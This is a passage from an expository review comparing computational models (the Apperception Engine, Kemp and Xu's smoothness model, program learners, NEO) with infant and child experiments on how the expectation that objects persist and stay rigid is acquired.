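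The 20 puzzles varied in grid size and in the number, direction and speed of the objects. The input averaged 109.2 bits, about the size of 14 characters of plain text. A puzzle counted as solved only if the engine got every hidden position right. The engine solved 18 puzzles (90%) and took 2.3 hours on average.

One of the rules it found can be written as follows:

p₁(X) and right(C₁, C₂) and in(X, C₁) → in(X, C₂) at the next step

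Under this rule, an object of type p₁ moves one cell to the right at each step, whether or not it is visible. The engine's language does not allow rules about individually named objects, so any rule it learns must hold for every object of the same type. Objects of another type in this puzzle moved left every second step, and the engine invented two alternating states to time their moves.

These results show that a learner that assumes persistence can work out hidden positions from very little data. However, the engine is also told which cells are adjacent and which object each observation refers to, so it does not have to identify an object that reappears. Infants have to decide whether the object that emerges from behind a screen is the one that went in, which the experiment with two screens tests. The engine also does not need to discover that nearer objects hide farther ones, because it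 can treat hidden positions as missing data without representing why they are missing.

### Which assumptions matter

Evans and colleagues removed parts of the engine to see how much each contributed, using three other kinds of problem: cellular automata (rows of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules), musical patterns, and letter sequences. The table shows how often each version predicted the whole next step correctly, along with results for some simpler methods.

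| Method | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Engine without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Engine without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Engine that keeps the first theory it finds | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| Repeat the previous step | 29.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Simple neural network | 15.5% | 1.3% | 17.9% |
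| Recurrent neural network | 3.3% | 0.0% | 18.7% |

Conceptual unity matters mainly because the frame axiom depends on its constraints. Without them, no fact contradicts any other, so every fact stays true forever, and a cell that has been on at one time and off at another counts as both at once. A learner needs constraints that specify which facts exclude each other in order to represent change as well as persistence.

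Accuracy fell only slightly on two of the three kinds of problem when the engine returned the first theory it found instead of the smallest. The engine searches simpler groups of theories before more complex ones, so the first theory it finds is likely to be fairly short anyway. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that a preference for short theories matters little.

The neural networks often did worse than repeating the previous step. Evans and colleagues trained each network only on the single short sequence it had to continue, and they attribute the weak results to this lack of data. The comparison is a fair test of learning from one sequence, but it doesn't show what a network could do after months of varied experience, which a four-month-old has had. Evans and colleagues also write that neural networks fail at occlusion tasks, but they report no network results for the 20 occlusion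 puzzles, and they did not test the engine with parts removed on those puzzles.

The original engine also requires perfect data, since a theory must explain every observation. The 2019 paper describes a version that tolerates errors by minimising a different cost:

cost = length of theory + β × number of observations it fails to explain

This is the same compromise between length and errors that the program learner makes, with β as the penalty for each error. Tolerating errors requires more data. On ten simple sequences, the original engine reached full accuracy after 10 steps, while the tolerant version needed about 30. But with 30% of the readings wrong, the tolerant version reached 88% accuracy, while the original did no better than chance.

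### Learning from images

*Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) extended the engine to images. A neural network labels the parts of each image, and when a label is uncertain, the engine receives alternatives, such as "this digit is a 1 or a 6". The engine looks for a short theory that fits one of the alternatives at each step. In one sequence of handwritten digits, the network rated the last digit more likely to be a 6, but the engine classified it as a 1 because a 1 fitted the simplest pattern in the whole sequence.

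That network had already learned to recognise digits. In another experiment, the system had to learn its labels and its rules together. It could therefore give every image the same label, so that nothing would seem to change and there would be nothing to explain. Evans and colleagues prevent this by penalising labels that cover many different images.

They illustrate the penalty with the sequence a, b, a, b, a, b, where each letter can appear as either of two images. With two labels, the penalty is 5 for the theory and 6 for the images, a total of 11. With one label, it is 1 for the theory and 12 for the images, a total of 13, so the system selects two labels. In Fränken and colleagues' model, by contrast, the network that encodes the images is trained before the search for programs begins, so the programs cannot influence which images it distinguishes.

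Evans and colleagues applied the joint method to Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The system used one 17-step sequence of noisy 20-by-20-pixel images and the man's moves to find movement rules that are correct for boards of any size. However, the researchers gave it the boundaries of the grid squares and a fixed number of persistent objects, each of which fits inside one square. The system therefore did not have to work out which surfaces belong to the same object, a problem infants face when they see stacked blocks or a partly hidden rod.

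### What each model assumes and explains

| | Kemp and Xu's smoothness model | Apperception Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about persistence | Matter never appears or vanishes | Every observed object exists at every step |
| Assumption about shape | Motion within an object is usually smooth | None, since each object fits in one cell |
| Information about the scene | Correct velocities and which parts are hidden | In the occlusion puzzles, named objects and the layout of the grid |
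| What it works out | The number of objects and the relative probability of different events | Rules of motion and hidden positions |
| Infant findings simulated | Stacked blocks, the car and obstacle, and two inertia experiments | None |

Kemp and Xu's model therefore has much more direct support as an account of infants, although younger infants don't respond as it predicts in one of the inertia experiments. Its success doesn't show that infants are born with these principles, because infants who had learned them before the experiment would respond the same way.

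The models would also respond differently to a block that passes behind a screen and does not come out. In Kemp and Xu's model, the block must still exist, so it must have stopped behind the screen. Stopping is a change in motion, which makes this event less probable than the block's reappearance. If someone then removed the screen and nothing was there, the model would assign this a probability of zero. It could not treat one impossible event as more surprising than another. Kemp and Xu suggest testing whether infants' responses to such violations vary in strength.

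If the Apperception Engine were given the same kind of input as in the occlusion puzzles, it would predict that the block kept moving and came out the other side. It would not count the block's absence as an error, because its input specifies where objects are but never specifies that a cell is empty. Unlike either of these models, Fränken and colleagues' learner could adopt a program that deletes the block.

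## What the choice of primitives already assumes

Kemp and Xu's model and the Apperception Engine have explicit assumptions about objects, but the program learner's assumptions are harder to see because they are built into its primitives, its visual codes and its treatment of hidden cells. The more knowledge of persistence and rigidity these parts supply, the less the learner has to discover.

### What each operation makes cheap

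A program's prior probability falls with its length, so the primitives determine which events the learner expects before it sees anything. Suppose every function or number in a program counts as one symbol, and each symbol multiplies the prior by 1/10.

| What the object does | Program | Symbols | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | (const) | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Moves sideways and keeps its shape | (move x n) | 2 | 1 in 100 |
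| Vanishes | (intersection (const) (complement)) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Melts from the top | (intersection (move y (neg n)) (const)) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |

The vanishing program was added for this example. It keeps only the cells that are both inside and outside the object, so it keeps none.

The learner favours rigid motion over melting by 1,000 to 1 before it sees the first frame, because "move" shifts every cell of a bitmask by the same amount, and a program needs extra operations to change the shape. The language does allow other changes of shape, but the programs for them are long. Intersecting a shape with a shifted copy of itself can isolate a single cell, and a union of shifted copies of that cell can build any other shape.

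The preference is also only for sliding, not for all rigid motion, because the primitives include no rotation. A spoon that turns on a table keeps its shape, but the learner has no short program for that motion. If "move" can act on the result of another operation, one program for turning a horizontal bar of two cells upright takes 11 symbols, and it works only for bars of that length.

The number functions also make steady motion the default assumption, because a fixed n moves the object equally far in every frame, while a changing speed requires a calculation with the frame number. Psychologists disagree about whether young infants expect steady motion.

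The primitives favor persistence in a similar way, because the shortest program leaves an object unchanged. They may also make it impossible for an object to appear from nothing. This happens if a program's only input is the object's own bitmask and shapes that leave one edge of the grid return at the opposite edge. Moving an empty bitmask then leaves it empty, and taking its complement fills the whole grid. Unions and intersections of empty and full grids are also empty or full. So once an object's bitmask is empty, no program can turn it back into a block.

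The choice of primitives affects what we can conclude from the reappearing block. A learner might explain that scene by supposing that one block ceased to exist behind the screen and another appeared there. If the language can't express this, the learner concludes that the same block continued behind the screen partly because the main alternative is unavailable.

### The same motion with a different kit

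A different set of primitives could let a program move each cell separately. For a vertical bar one cell wide and four cells tall, the instruction "move the cell in row 3 right by 1" needs three symbols, for the operation, the row and the distance, and "delete the cell in row 1" needs two. A third set adds a general instruction to repeat an operation for every cell.

| One step of the bar | Whole-shape kit | Single-cell kit | Single-cell kit with repetition |
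|---|---|---|---|
| All four cells move right by 1 | 2 symbols | 12 symbols | 3 symbols |
| The top cell disappears | 5 symbols | 2 symbols | 2 symbols |
| Each cell moves in its own direction | long | 12 symbols | 12 symbols |

If the primitives act on single cells, a program that deletes one cell of a four-cell bar is shorter than one that moves the whole bar rigidly, and a rigid move takes as long a program as sending the cells in different directions. If each cell can move up, down, left or right, there are 256 combinations of equal length, and only four of them keep the bar's shape.

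The choice of primitives also changes how much data the learner needs. With the error penalty *b* set to 1, a program that leaves the bar in place makes eight errors per prediction. In the whole-shape kit, describing the movement takes one extra symbol, so after two frames the learner prefers the program that moves the bar. In the single-cell kit, each cell's instruction divides the prior by 1,000 and removes only two errors per prediction, so the learner needs five frames before it favors adding the instruction.

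More frames would not solve the problem of hidden parts. Suppose a screen covers row 3 from the second frame on, and the learner treats the cells behind it as missing data. With the single-cell kit, an instruction to move the hidden cell adds three symbols to the program without preventing any errors, so the learner would move the other three cells and leave that one behind. With the whole-shape kit, the hidden cell moves with the others because no shorter program separates them.

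The repetition kit gives the same answer as the whole-shape kit, and it is the best case for a general learner. Repetition is useful for counting, grammar and music as well as objects, and it makes shared motion a good way to shorten a description. A learner with this kit could discover that a bar's cells move together. However, the learner still needs a way to decide which cells "every cell" refers to.

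### Which cells belong together, and which are hidden

In Fränken and colleagues' model, the visual codes already specify which parts of an image belong to which object before the program search begins, whereas an infant looking at a striped ball on a striped rug has to work this out.

The encoder does not guarantee this grouping. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024) compares an ordinary VQ-VAE, whose codes describe patches of an image, with a modified network whose codes align with objects and their properties. The modified network did better on later tasks and on images unlike those it was trained on. Fränken and colleagues use an ordinary VQ-VAE, so any match between codes and objects in their scenes is probably because the blocks are simple.

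Filling in hidden cells also requires deciding how the learner will know which cells are hidden and which are empty. Baillargeon and colleagues think infants work out occlusion by reasoning from persistence. A model that is given this distinction and then infers persistence works in the opposite order.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this kind of problem affects every theory of concept learning. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) distinguish three versions of his argument.

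Fodor's 1975 version starts from the idea that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. A learner can only test a hypothesis it can express. If the new concept is a combination of old ones, the learner could already express it. If it is a new primitive, the learner can't state its meaning using the old concepts, so it can't form the hypothesis it would need to test. Either way, learning never lets a learner express anything it couldn't express before.

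In 1981 Fodor added the claim that most everyday concepts, even that of a carburettor, are primitive and therefore unlearned, because attempts to define everyday words in simpler terms had mostly failed. By 2008 he no longer needed this claim. He argued that even combinations of concepts cannot be learned, because someone who tests whether a word means "green or triangular" must already be able to think of things as green or triangular.

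Applied to infants, the argument implies that a learner can find the rule "objects keep their shape" only if its language could state that rule from the start. Fränken and colleagues' learner fits this description, because its primitives define every program it can find and the data only change the programs' probabilities.

### Expressible is not the same as possessed

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, accepts this description but denies that it rules out learning. A typewriter with unlimited paper can produce *The Tempest*, but someone has to type the play before anyone can read or edit it. Similarly, a learner's latent hypotheses are all those it could represent, and its explicit hypotheses are those it is considering. The learner learns by making latent hypotheses explicit and testing them.

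Perfors also argues that every learner must have a latent set of hypotheses. If some process added new hypotheses to that set, the rules of the process would define a larger set that contained them all along. The only alternative is for hypotheses to appear at random, with no explanation. Fodor's point is therefore "true but trivial", and the useful question is what a particular learner has built in.

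Michael Deigan's 2022 reply, which Rule and Piantadosi discuss, applies to the object model because it concerns learners that sample hypotheses at random. Such a learner might find a program once by chance and not find it again for a very long time. Deigan argues that the learner cannot reliably represent a hypothesis until it has sampled and labeled it, so sampling can produce real learning. But this argument would not apply to a learner that searched the same programs in a fixed order.

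Rule and Piantadosi replace the yes-or-no question of whether a mind has a concept with a measure:

degree of possession = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify concept c, in bits, and R(c) is the information the learner still has to get from its surroundings. For example, the text of *The Hobbit* takes about 587,000 bits to type letter by letter. Any word processor with a keyboard can produce the book, but one that also has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters already contains nearly all the information needed. It requires only about 57 more bits, to put the chapters in order.

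The same measure gives a rough figure for how much "move" assumes. At a factor of ten per symbol, each symbol carries about 3.3 bits. Moving the four-cell bar takes about 40 bits with the single-cell kit and about 7 with the whole-shape kit. If we take 40 bits as the total needed to move the bar and keep its shape, the whole-shape kit already contains about 33 of them, or five sixths.

The calculation depends on treating the single-cell kit as neutral. Rule and Piantadosi note that totals measured in two general languages differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every concept. The constant matters little for something as long as a novel, but for a concept of 40 bits it can easily be larger than the concept itself. The choice of language could therefore decide whether an infant appears to know almost everything about rigidity or almost nothing.

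### Rich concepts from very small kits

A more ambitious reply to Fodor is that the starting kit need not include anything like objects. Some tiny systems are Turing-universal, meaning they can carry out any computation. Rule 110 has two symbols, black and white squares, and eight rules for changing a row of them. Combinatory logic needs only two functions, S and K. *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood* makes the same point about such systems, which build in little beyond the ability to combine functions. Rule and Piantadosi argue that if a mind has a universal kit, no concept could increase what it can express in principle, so learning must consist of something else.

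A learner may gain new primitives partly by chunking, which means naming a combination and then using it as a single part. A mind that can combine only five symbols at a time cannot directly form a thought that needs six. After naming two groups of three, it can form that thought with two symbols. The whole-shape "move" could be such a chunk. A learner that often used "for every cell, move right by 1" could name it, and from then on rigid motion would be as easy to express as if "move" had been built in. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* describes a program learner that reuses fragments of earlier programs and can build new basic terms from them. Even so, that learner started with terms for reading an object's spots and stripes, along with arithmetic and the numbers from 0 to 3.

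There is a practical reason to start with more specific primitives than the combinators S and K. A set of primitives that can express every program can also express countless useless ones, a problem Spelke has called the "curse of a compositional mind", according to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. S and K include no grid, distance or video frame. A learner that started with them would have to build all of these before it could consider a moving block, and ten frames would be too little data to justify programs that long. Universality answers Fodor's claim that new concepts are impossible, but it does not explain how anyone learns new concepts quickly.

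Modellers can shorten the search by taking their starting knowledge from a language model's training instead of hand-made primitives. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose hypotheses in English and Python. They tested their model on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, which people had learned in an earlier study. With five proposals at a time, it predicted which rules people found hard much better than an earlier model that searched up to 500,000 programs in a specially designed language. This approach doesn't help explain how infants learn that objects persist, because the training text comes from people who already know it.

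### Why a suitable kit may be core knowledge

Defenders of core knowledge can accept all these replies to Fodor and keep their position. They can argue that if a learner learns within ten frames that objects keep their shape only because its primitives shift whole shapes, those primitives are the innate knowledge of objects that the model was supposed to replace. The linguist Ray Jackendoff made a related point about concepts in general when he wrote that learning can consist only of "creating novel combinations of primitives already innately available". Rule and Piantadosi say their proposal is compatible with innate core systems for reasoning about objects.

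Whether this answer works depends on whether each part of the kit has uses beyond objects.

| Part of the model | Principle about objects it resembles | Case for calling it general |
|---|---|---|
| "Move" shifts a whole bitmask | Rigidity | The same operation could shift a melody or a row of numbers |
| "Const" is the shortest program | Persistence | Facts of many kinds stay the same by default |
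| One bitmask for each visual code | Cohesion | The encoder groups by appearance and has no concept of an object |
| Hidden cells count as missing data | Occlusion | Weak, unless the learner finds out for itself what hides what |

Most of these parts look general on their own, but together they come close to Spelke's principles, and the treatment of hidden cells is hard to describe without mentioning objects or surfaces. The evidence from the eight scenes favors the core-knowledge view. Fränken and colleagues have shown that the starting assumptions can be much smaller than a full theory of objects, but not that they can leave out objects altogether.

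A primitive that is useful in a model need not exist in infants' brains. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) notes that Bayesian models usually describe which hypotheses people favour without explaining how the preference arises. Its experiments transferred such preferences into neural networks, which then learned quickly without the original symbolic machinery. An infant could likewise favour rigid motion as strongly as the program learner does without having anything in its brain that corresponds to "move". The infant could also have learned the preference earlier because, as Perfors points out, a learner could choose the primitives for one level at a higher level.

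### A learner that makes its own primitives

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Theorizer (NEO), a system that learns its primitives from data. It trains on pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after, with no description of what happened in between.

An encoder turns the earlier observation into a list of numbers, the state. A network called the theory programmer compares this state with the encoded later observation and picks an entry from a codebook, as a VQ-VAE does. Each entry stands for a primitive but has no meaning before training. A second network, the shared executor, applies the chosen entry to the state and produces a new state. The two networks repeat these steps, and the sequence of chosen entries is the program. Because the same executor handles every example, training pushes each entry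 towards an operation that is useful in many of them.

A decoder turns the state after each step back into an observation. NEO then chooses the program length k that minimises

λᵏ × error after k steps

If λ is above 1, every extra step has to reduce the error enough to be worth adding. Training also penalises intermediate states that change when NEO decodes them and encodes them again, which keeps every step close to a possible observation.

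Baek and colleagues tested NEO on a 10-by-10 grid in which one object moves up, down, left or right. In the hardest version, the training pairs came from only 11 combinations of one to three moves. "Up" was the only move that occurred alone, so NEO had to extract the other three from combinations. In each test, NEO inferred a program from one pair and applied that program to a new starting position. The table shows how often the result was exactly right.

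| Method | Familiar combinations | New combinations of up to three moves | Four to eight moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 91.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| NEO, choosing among 64 sampled programs | 97.0% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| One discrete code for the whole change | 98.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One continuous code for the whole change | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last method reproduced 97.5% of the familiar pairs it had just seen, but almost never transferred the change to another starting position. Its code seems to have stored the answer instead of the change. NEO's codebook, by contrast, contained an entry for each of the four moves.

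NEO had more trouble with arithmetic, where the hidden operations multiply a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. After training on about a third of the combinations, it correctly transferred 34.5% of new short combinations and 3.8% of longer ones. Sampling 1,024 programs raised these scores to 75.9% and 52.4%, which suggests it had learned useful operations but often chose the wrong sequence. On edited photographs, its average error for new combinations was 0.12, compared with 0.16 or 0.17 for the other methods and 0.21 for leaving the picture unchanged.

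Baek and colleagues describe λ, which sets the preference for short programs, as greater than 1, but in the main grid experiments they set it to 0.95 or 1.00. At 0.95 the formula slightly favours longer programs, and at 1.00 it is neutral. When they gave NEO 36 codebook entries and raised λ to 1.2, the codebook could reproduce only 21.3% of single moves, and transfer to new combinations fell to 16.0%. The formula penalises each step regardless of what the entry does, so an entry for "right, then down" gets the same penalty as one for "right". A strong preference for short programs therefore favours memorising combinations. Fränken and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the primitives in advance.

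### What NEO still takes for granted

NEO replaces hand-made primitives with a great deal of data. For the grid, Baek and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on 2,000,000 single images, then trained the rest of the system on 100,000 pairs. The encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, so it starts with a bias towards describing a thing the same way wherever it is. The researchers also chose the size of the codebook, the maximum program length and λ. Removing the penalty on unrealistic intermediate states reduced transfer to zero.

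The tests also leave out most of what makes objects hard for infants. The grid has a single object, so the tests don't require NEO to work out which surfaces belong together. Every movement is a shift, so the tests can't show whether NEO favors rigid motion over motion that changes an object's shape. NEO also receives the later observation before it selects a program, whereas an infant watching a ball roll behind a screen has to form an expectation first. Baek and colleagues list partial observability among the conditions in which their method may fail.

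NEO shows that a learner can acquire something like "move right" without being given it, even when that move never occurs alone. NEO derives its primitives from the changes it has seen, so they should be different in a world where things change differently. Checking for this difference would be a good test of any learner that is supposed to have discovered rigidity.

### Tests that would separate discovery from supply

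Fränken and colleagues used the same set of primitives throughout and did not report results with any of them removed. The following changes to a program learner would help show where its expectations come from.

| Change | Result if the kit supplied the expectation | Result if the learner discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "move" with single-cell moves and general repetition | Hidden parts of a moving object stay behind | Hidden parts move with the visible ones |
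| Add stretching and bending at the same cost as moving | No preference for rigid motion in a new object | The preference returns after several scenes with rigid objects |
| Train on scenes in which most objects melt | A new block should still keep its shape | A new block should melt |
| Add operations that create and remove objects cheaply | A reappearing block counts as a second object | Experience leads the learner to prefer one lasting object |
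| Withhold which cells are hidden | A block behind a screen no longer exists | The learner works out that nearer things hide farther ones |

The melting world is the most informative of these tests because it changes the evidence while keeping the primitives the same. The learner must carry something over from one scene to the next, for example by naming useful pieces of programs.

If the model failed to learn the expectation with a weaker set of primitives, the random search might have missed a long program. Researchers could check this by calculating the posterior probability of the intended program and comparing it with that of the program the search returned. A higher value for the intended program would mean that the search had failed, while a lower value would mean that the data were not enough to justify the expectation without the original primitives.

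## Experiments that give infants, children and newborn chicks new evidence

Researchers can train a program learner in a world where most objects melt, but they can show human infants only a few minutes of unusual motion. They have more control with newly hatched chicks, because they can determine almost everything a chick sees.

### Two minutes of watching a visible ball

Johnson, Amso and Slemmer (2003), in *Development of object concepts in infancy*, tracked infants' eyes while a ball moved back and forth on a screen, passing behind a box in the middle. An infant who looks to the far side of the box before the ball comes out seems to expect it there. Johnson and Shuwairi (2009), in *Learning and memory facilitate predictive tracking in 4-month-olds*, report that six-month-olds anticipated the ball in about 44% of the eye movements included in the analysis, and four-month-olds in about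 30%. Four-month-olds who had first watched the ball cross for two minutes with no box in the way reached 46%.

The untrained four-month-olds may not have been anticipating anything. In another condition, the ball came out on either side at random, so infants had nothing to gain by looking ahead. Johnson (2010), in *How Infants Learn About the Visual World*, reports that four-month-olds made about as many "anticipations" with this ball as with the regular one. Johnson concludes that their eyes were wandering and sometimes landed in the right place.

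Training on a ball that moved up and down also raised the share, to 50%, although the hidden path was still horizontal. The infants had therefore learned more than to move their eyes sideways. The same training made no reliable difference at six months.

Johnson and Shuwairi repeated the experiment with 60 four-month-olds, 12 in each of five conditions. In each 30-second trial, the ball crossed the screen 12 times. An eye movement counted as an anticipation if it began before the ball reappeared or less than 150 milliseconds afterward, which is too soon for a reaction.

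| What infants saw before the test | Anticipations |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.6% |
| Four trials with a visible ball | 39.9% |
| Four trials, then a 30-minute break | 24.5% |
| Four trials, a 30-minute break and one reminder trial | 32.6% |
| One trial with a visible ball | 22.7% |

The benefit disappeared within half an hour, but a reminder trial restored much of it. The same trial did not help infants without earlier training, so the trained infants must have kept some memory of the training.

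The averages slightly exaggerate the effect because anticipations declined as the test went on, and untrained infants had eight trials with the box while trained infants had only four. If we compare the first four trials for each group, the gap shrinks from about 13 percentage points to 10 or 11.

Over eight trials, the untrained four-month-olds had 96 chances to see the ball go behind the box and come out again, yet their anticipations fell from 35% on the first trial to 28% on the last. Boredom could have masked some learning. Still, this fits poorly with Fränken and colleagues' program learner, which can fill in a hidden block after it reappears once. The infants improved only when they could see the ball's whole path.

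A different kind of program learner could explain this. It would find a rule, such as "keep moving steadily", while the ball was visible, then try it on a new scene that contains a box or has the ball moving in a new direction. Fränken and colleagues' model would need an extra step to do this.

Two minutes of training may not have taught the infants persistence itself. Johnson estimates that infants have had several hundred hours of visual experience by the age of two months, so these four-month-olds had already seen many things move, and the training may have helped them use what they already knew. Science News' *Babies show eye for object lessons* reports a similar reply from advocates of innate knowledge, who say that infants under six months know a ball behind a screen should still be there when someone removes the screen, but cannot yet track objects systematically with their eyes. On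 this view, the training improved the infants' tracking. The result with vertical motion counts against the narrowest version of this reply, but following a ball in one direction could still be good practice for following it in another.

Brief exposure also affects whether infants see touching objects as connected or separate. Johnson and Shuwairi describe experiments from 1998 in which Amy Needham and Baillargeon showed two touching objects to infants of four and a half months. The infants took the objects to be connected, unless they had first seen either one alone, in which case they took them to be separate. A rule about touching surfaces can't produce this difference, since the surfaces touched in both cases. The infants who had seen one object alone must have remembered it and recognised it in its new position.

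### A path that bends out of sight

Six-month-olds can learn very quickly from hidden motion. Kochukhova and Gredebäck (2007), in *Learning about Occlusion; Initial Assumptions and Rapid Adjustments*, showed them a ball, seen from above, rolling across a floor and under a round wooden cover that hid it completely for 0.7 seconds. For 19 infants, the ball came from varying directions and always went straight on. For 21 others, it turned 90 degrees under the cover and followed the same path every time.

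Kochukhova and Gredebäck counted an infant's look across the cover as a prediction if it came before the ball reappeared or less than 200 milliseconds afterward. They also checked whether the infant looked at the correct side. The ball could come out on any of three sides, so an infant who guessed would be right about a third of the time.

| Infants | First passage | Second passage | Third passage |
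|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| Bent path | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| Bent path, new group | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| New group, 15 minutes later | 17% | 75% | 57% |
| New group, the next day | 45% | 73% | 54% |

On the first bent passage, every prediction was for the side straight ahead. The infants had therefore come to the laboratory expecting straight motion, and after two counterexamples many of them stopped expecting it of this ball. By the sixteenth and last passage, the first bent-path group predicted correctly 86% of the time.

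Each percentage in the table comes from very few eye movements, because infants predicted the ball's return on only about half of the passages they attended to. That is roughly six predictions per passage in the bent condition. The improvement over all 16 passages is better supported than any single percentage, and it appeared in both groups. At first the improvement did not last well, and after a 15-minute break most first predictions were wrong again, but infants recovered by the next passage. A day later, they started at 45% correct.

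The speed of this change limits how strongly the infants can have believed in straight paths beforehand. Suppose each bent passage makes the rule "it turns" nine times more probable relative to "it goes straight", so that two passages favour turning by 81 to 1. A Bayesian learner that switches after two passages must have started with odds of no more than about 81 to 1 in favour of going straight.

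This result also bears on Spelke's dispute with Kemp and Xu over inertia. The six-month-olds predicted straight motion from the first passage, which supports Kemp and Xu, although their model makes the same prediction for four-month-olds. But two examples were enough to change this expectation, so it is fairly weak, as Spelke argues.

Kochukhova and Gredebäck suggest that infants learn both kinds of prediction from experience. In their view, the straight prediction is better practised because infants have seen many things move in straight lines and only a few balls turn under a cover. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because an infant born with a preference for straight paths, and able to override it, would make the same predictions.

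Baillargeon and the computer scientist Gerald DeJong have proposed another reason why infants might need only a few examples. They suggest that an infant first notices that similar events have different outcomes, then looks for a difference between the events that would explain this, and keeps the resulting rule if a few more cases agree with it. For example, an infant might notice that some toys stick up above a low screen and others do not. If objects persist and keep their height, the tall toys have to stick up, so the infant can explain the pattern and does not need many more examples. Theuer and colleagues describe evidence that infants sort events into categories such as occlusion, containment and collision, and in Baillargeon and DeJong's account, infants learn separate rules for each category.

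Like Baillargeon's account of how infants come to understand occlusion, this one assumes persistence, so it can't explain how infants would learn it. The bent path is also hard for it to explain, because infants learned where the ball would come out even though nothing in the display showed why it should turn. A defender could answer that the infants learned a fact about one ball and one cover, not a general rule about occlusion. The drop after 15 minutes fits that answer. Showing the infants a new ball and a new cover after the bent passages would be a good test, since only a general rule should carry over.

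### Children who continue new patterns

None of these experiments shows how infants store what they learn. A six-month-old who looks to the left of the cover may have learned a rule, or may just associate that side with the ball. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct signs of rules in older children. They tested children in California and Tsimane' children in the Bolivian Amazon, whose communities live mainly by hunting, fishing, gathering and farming. Many of the Tsimane' children had little schooling.

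In the first experiment, 97 children aged 3 to 13 watched someone put coloured balls into bins for four steps, then had about 50 seconds to continue the pattern. The simplest pattern alternated between putting red balls in one bin and blue balls in the other. Another alternated one ball of one colour with two of the other. In a third, each move included an extra ball of a fixed colour.

Pitt and colleagues then analysed each child's sequence of moves. They hid one move at a time and used a program learner to predict it from the rest. The program learner worked much like Yang and Piantadosi's model of language, with primitives such as "repeat", "reverse", "count" and "if". For children who had not yet mastered counting, the programs predicted 90% of the hidden moves. For 95 of the 97 children, the programs outperformed models based on how often each move occurred, or on the one or two moves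 before it.

Children in this experiment could have done well by repeating what they had seen, which the second experiment made impossible. In that experiment, 43 Tsimane' children, aged 7 to 12, saw rows of coloured shapes in patterns such as ABBA or ABBCCC and were asked to make a "sibling" of each row out of different shapes. Sometimes the new row had to be longer or include an extra kind of shape, so the children couldn't just swap each old shape for a new one.

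In 45% of these responses, the child produced one of the rows that Pitt and colleagues had listed in advance as sharing the pattern's structure. In 17 of the 18 combinations of pattern and task, the children's rows were reliably closer to the listed answers than shuffled versions of the same rows were. The exception was ABBA with new shapes, where children often made an alternating row, perhaps because they had just been working on one.

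These children clearly learned something abstract from a single example. The comparison between models is less decisive. Pitt and colleagues note that the simpler models generally do badly because one short response contains little information about which move tends to follow which. The primitives also suit the task, since "repeat" helps with repeating patterns and "reverse" with mirror patterns. In the first experiment, the demonstrator named the colour and number of balls aloud at each step, which may have made the rule easier to find.

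Pitt and colleagues claim that children infer rules as well as statistical regularities, and that the process resembles program induction, but not that children use these particular primitives or search in this way. Their evidence makes it more likely that humans have the kind of general-purpose learner Fränken and colleagues have in mind. But the youngest children were three years old, and sorting balls doesn't show how anyone came to expect objects to persist. The closest evidence from infancy that Pitt and colleagues cite is that seven-month-olds can tell AAB sequences from ABB sequences even when the sounds or pictures are new, but infants that age have already been keeping track of hidden objects for months.

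### Objects that turn up behind the wrong screen

If people learn from experience that objects move on connected paths, then the right experience might make them give up this belief. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, tested this idea with 209 adults and 96 children aged four to six. In one test, an object went down behind one of two screens with a gap between them. When the screens disappeared, some participants saw the object where it had gone in, and others saw it where the other screen had been, though nobody had seen it cross the gap.

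People who had seen no counterevidence expected a new object to stay behind the screen it went behind. After four or six of the strange events, both adults and children tended to expect it behind the other screen, and four events worked as well as six. They applied the new rule to new objects, to doors in place of screens and, less consistently, to objects that moved in from the side. Children's choices were noisier, and adults were more likely to adopt the new rule.

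Liu and Xu also asked participants why the events had happened. The strange physical events included balls that seemed to pass through walls and cars that set other things moving without touching them. When asked about these events, about a third of participants accepted what they had seen, saying for example that the apple had jumped to the other screen. Just under half suggested a cause that left the principle intact. One adult proposed an underground passage between the screens, and one child thought that the screens might be magic. The idea of an underground passage affects how the choices can be interpreted, because someone who believes in it will look behind the other screen without giving up any belief about how objects move.

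Liu and Xu suggest that the findings may challenge the core-knowledge view, because principles that people can unlearn so easily might be learned in the first place. Another explanation they offer is that people know that events on a screen need not follow the rules of the real world. This second explanation seems more likely for adults, who have watched films with cuts and special effects, and a few of whom said that the videos had been edited. Liu and Xu also mention preliminary results from an experiment with real objects in which infants, too, seem to suspend core principles. If those results hold up, they will be harder to explain by what people know about screens.

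How easily a belief changes is a poor guide to whether it is innate or learned. Liu and Xu describe the assumption that light comes from above as an innate perceptual prior, and cite an experiment in which adults revised it quickly once their sense of touch contradicted it. A learner can also pick up an expectation during a short period early in life and then stop revising it.

### Chicks that never saw anything hidden

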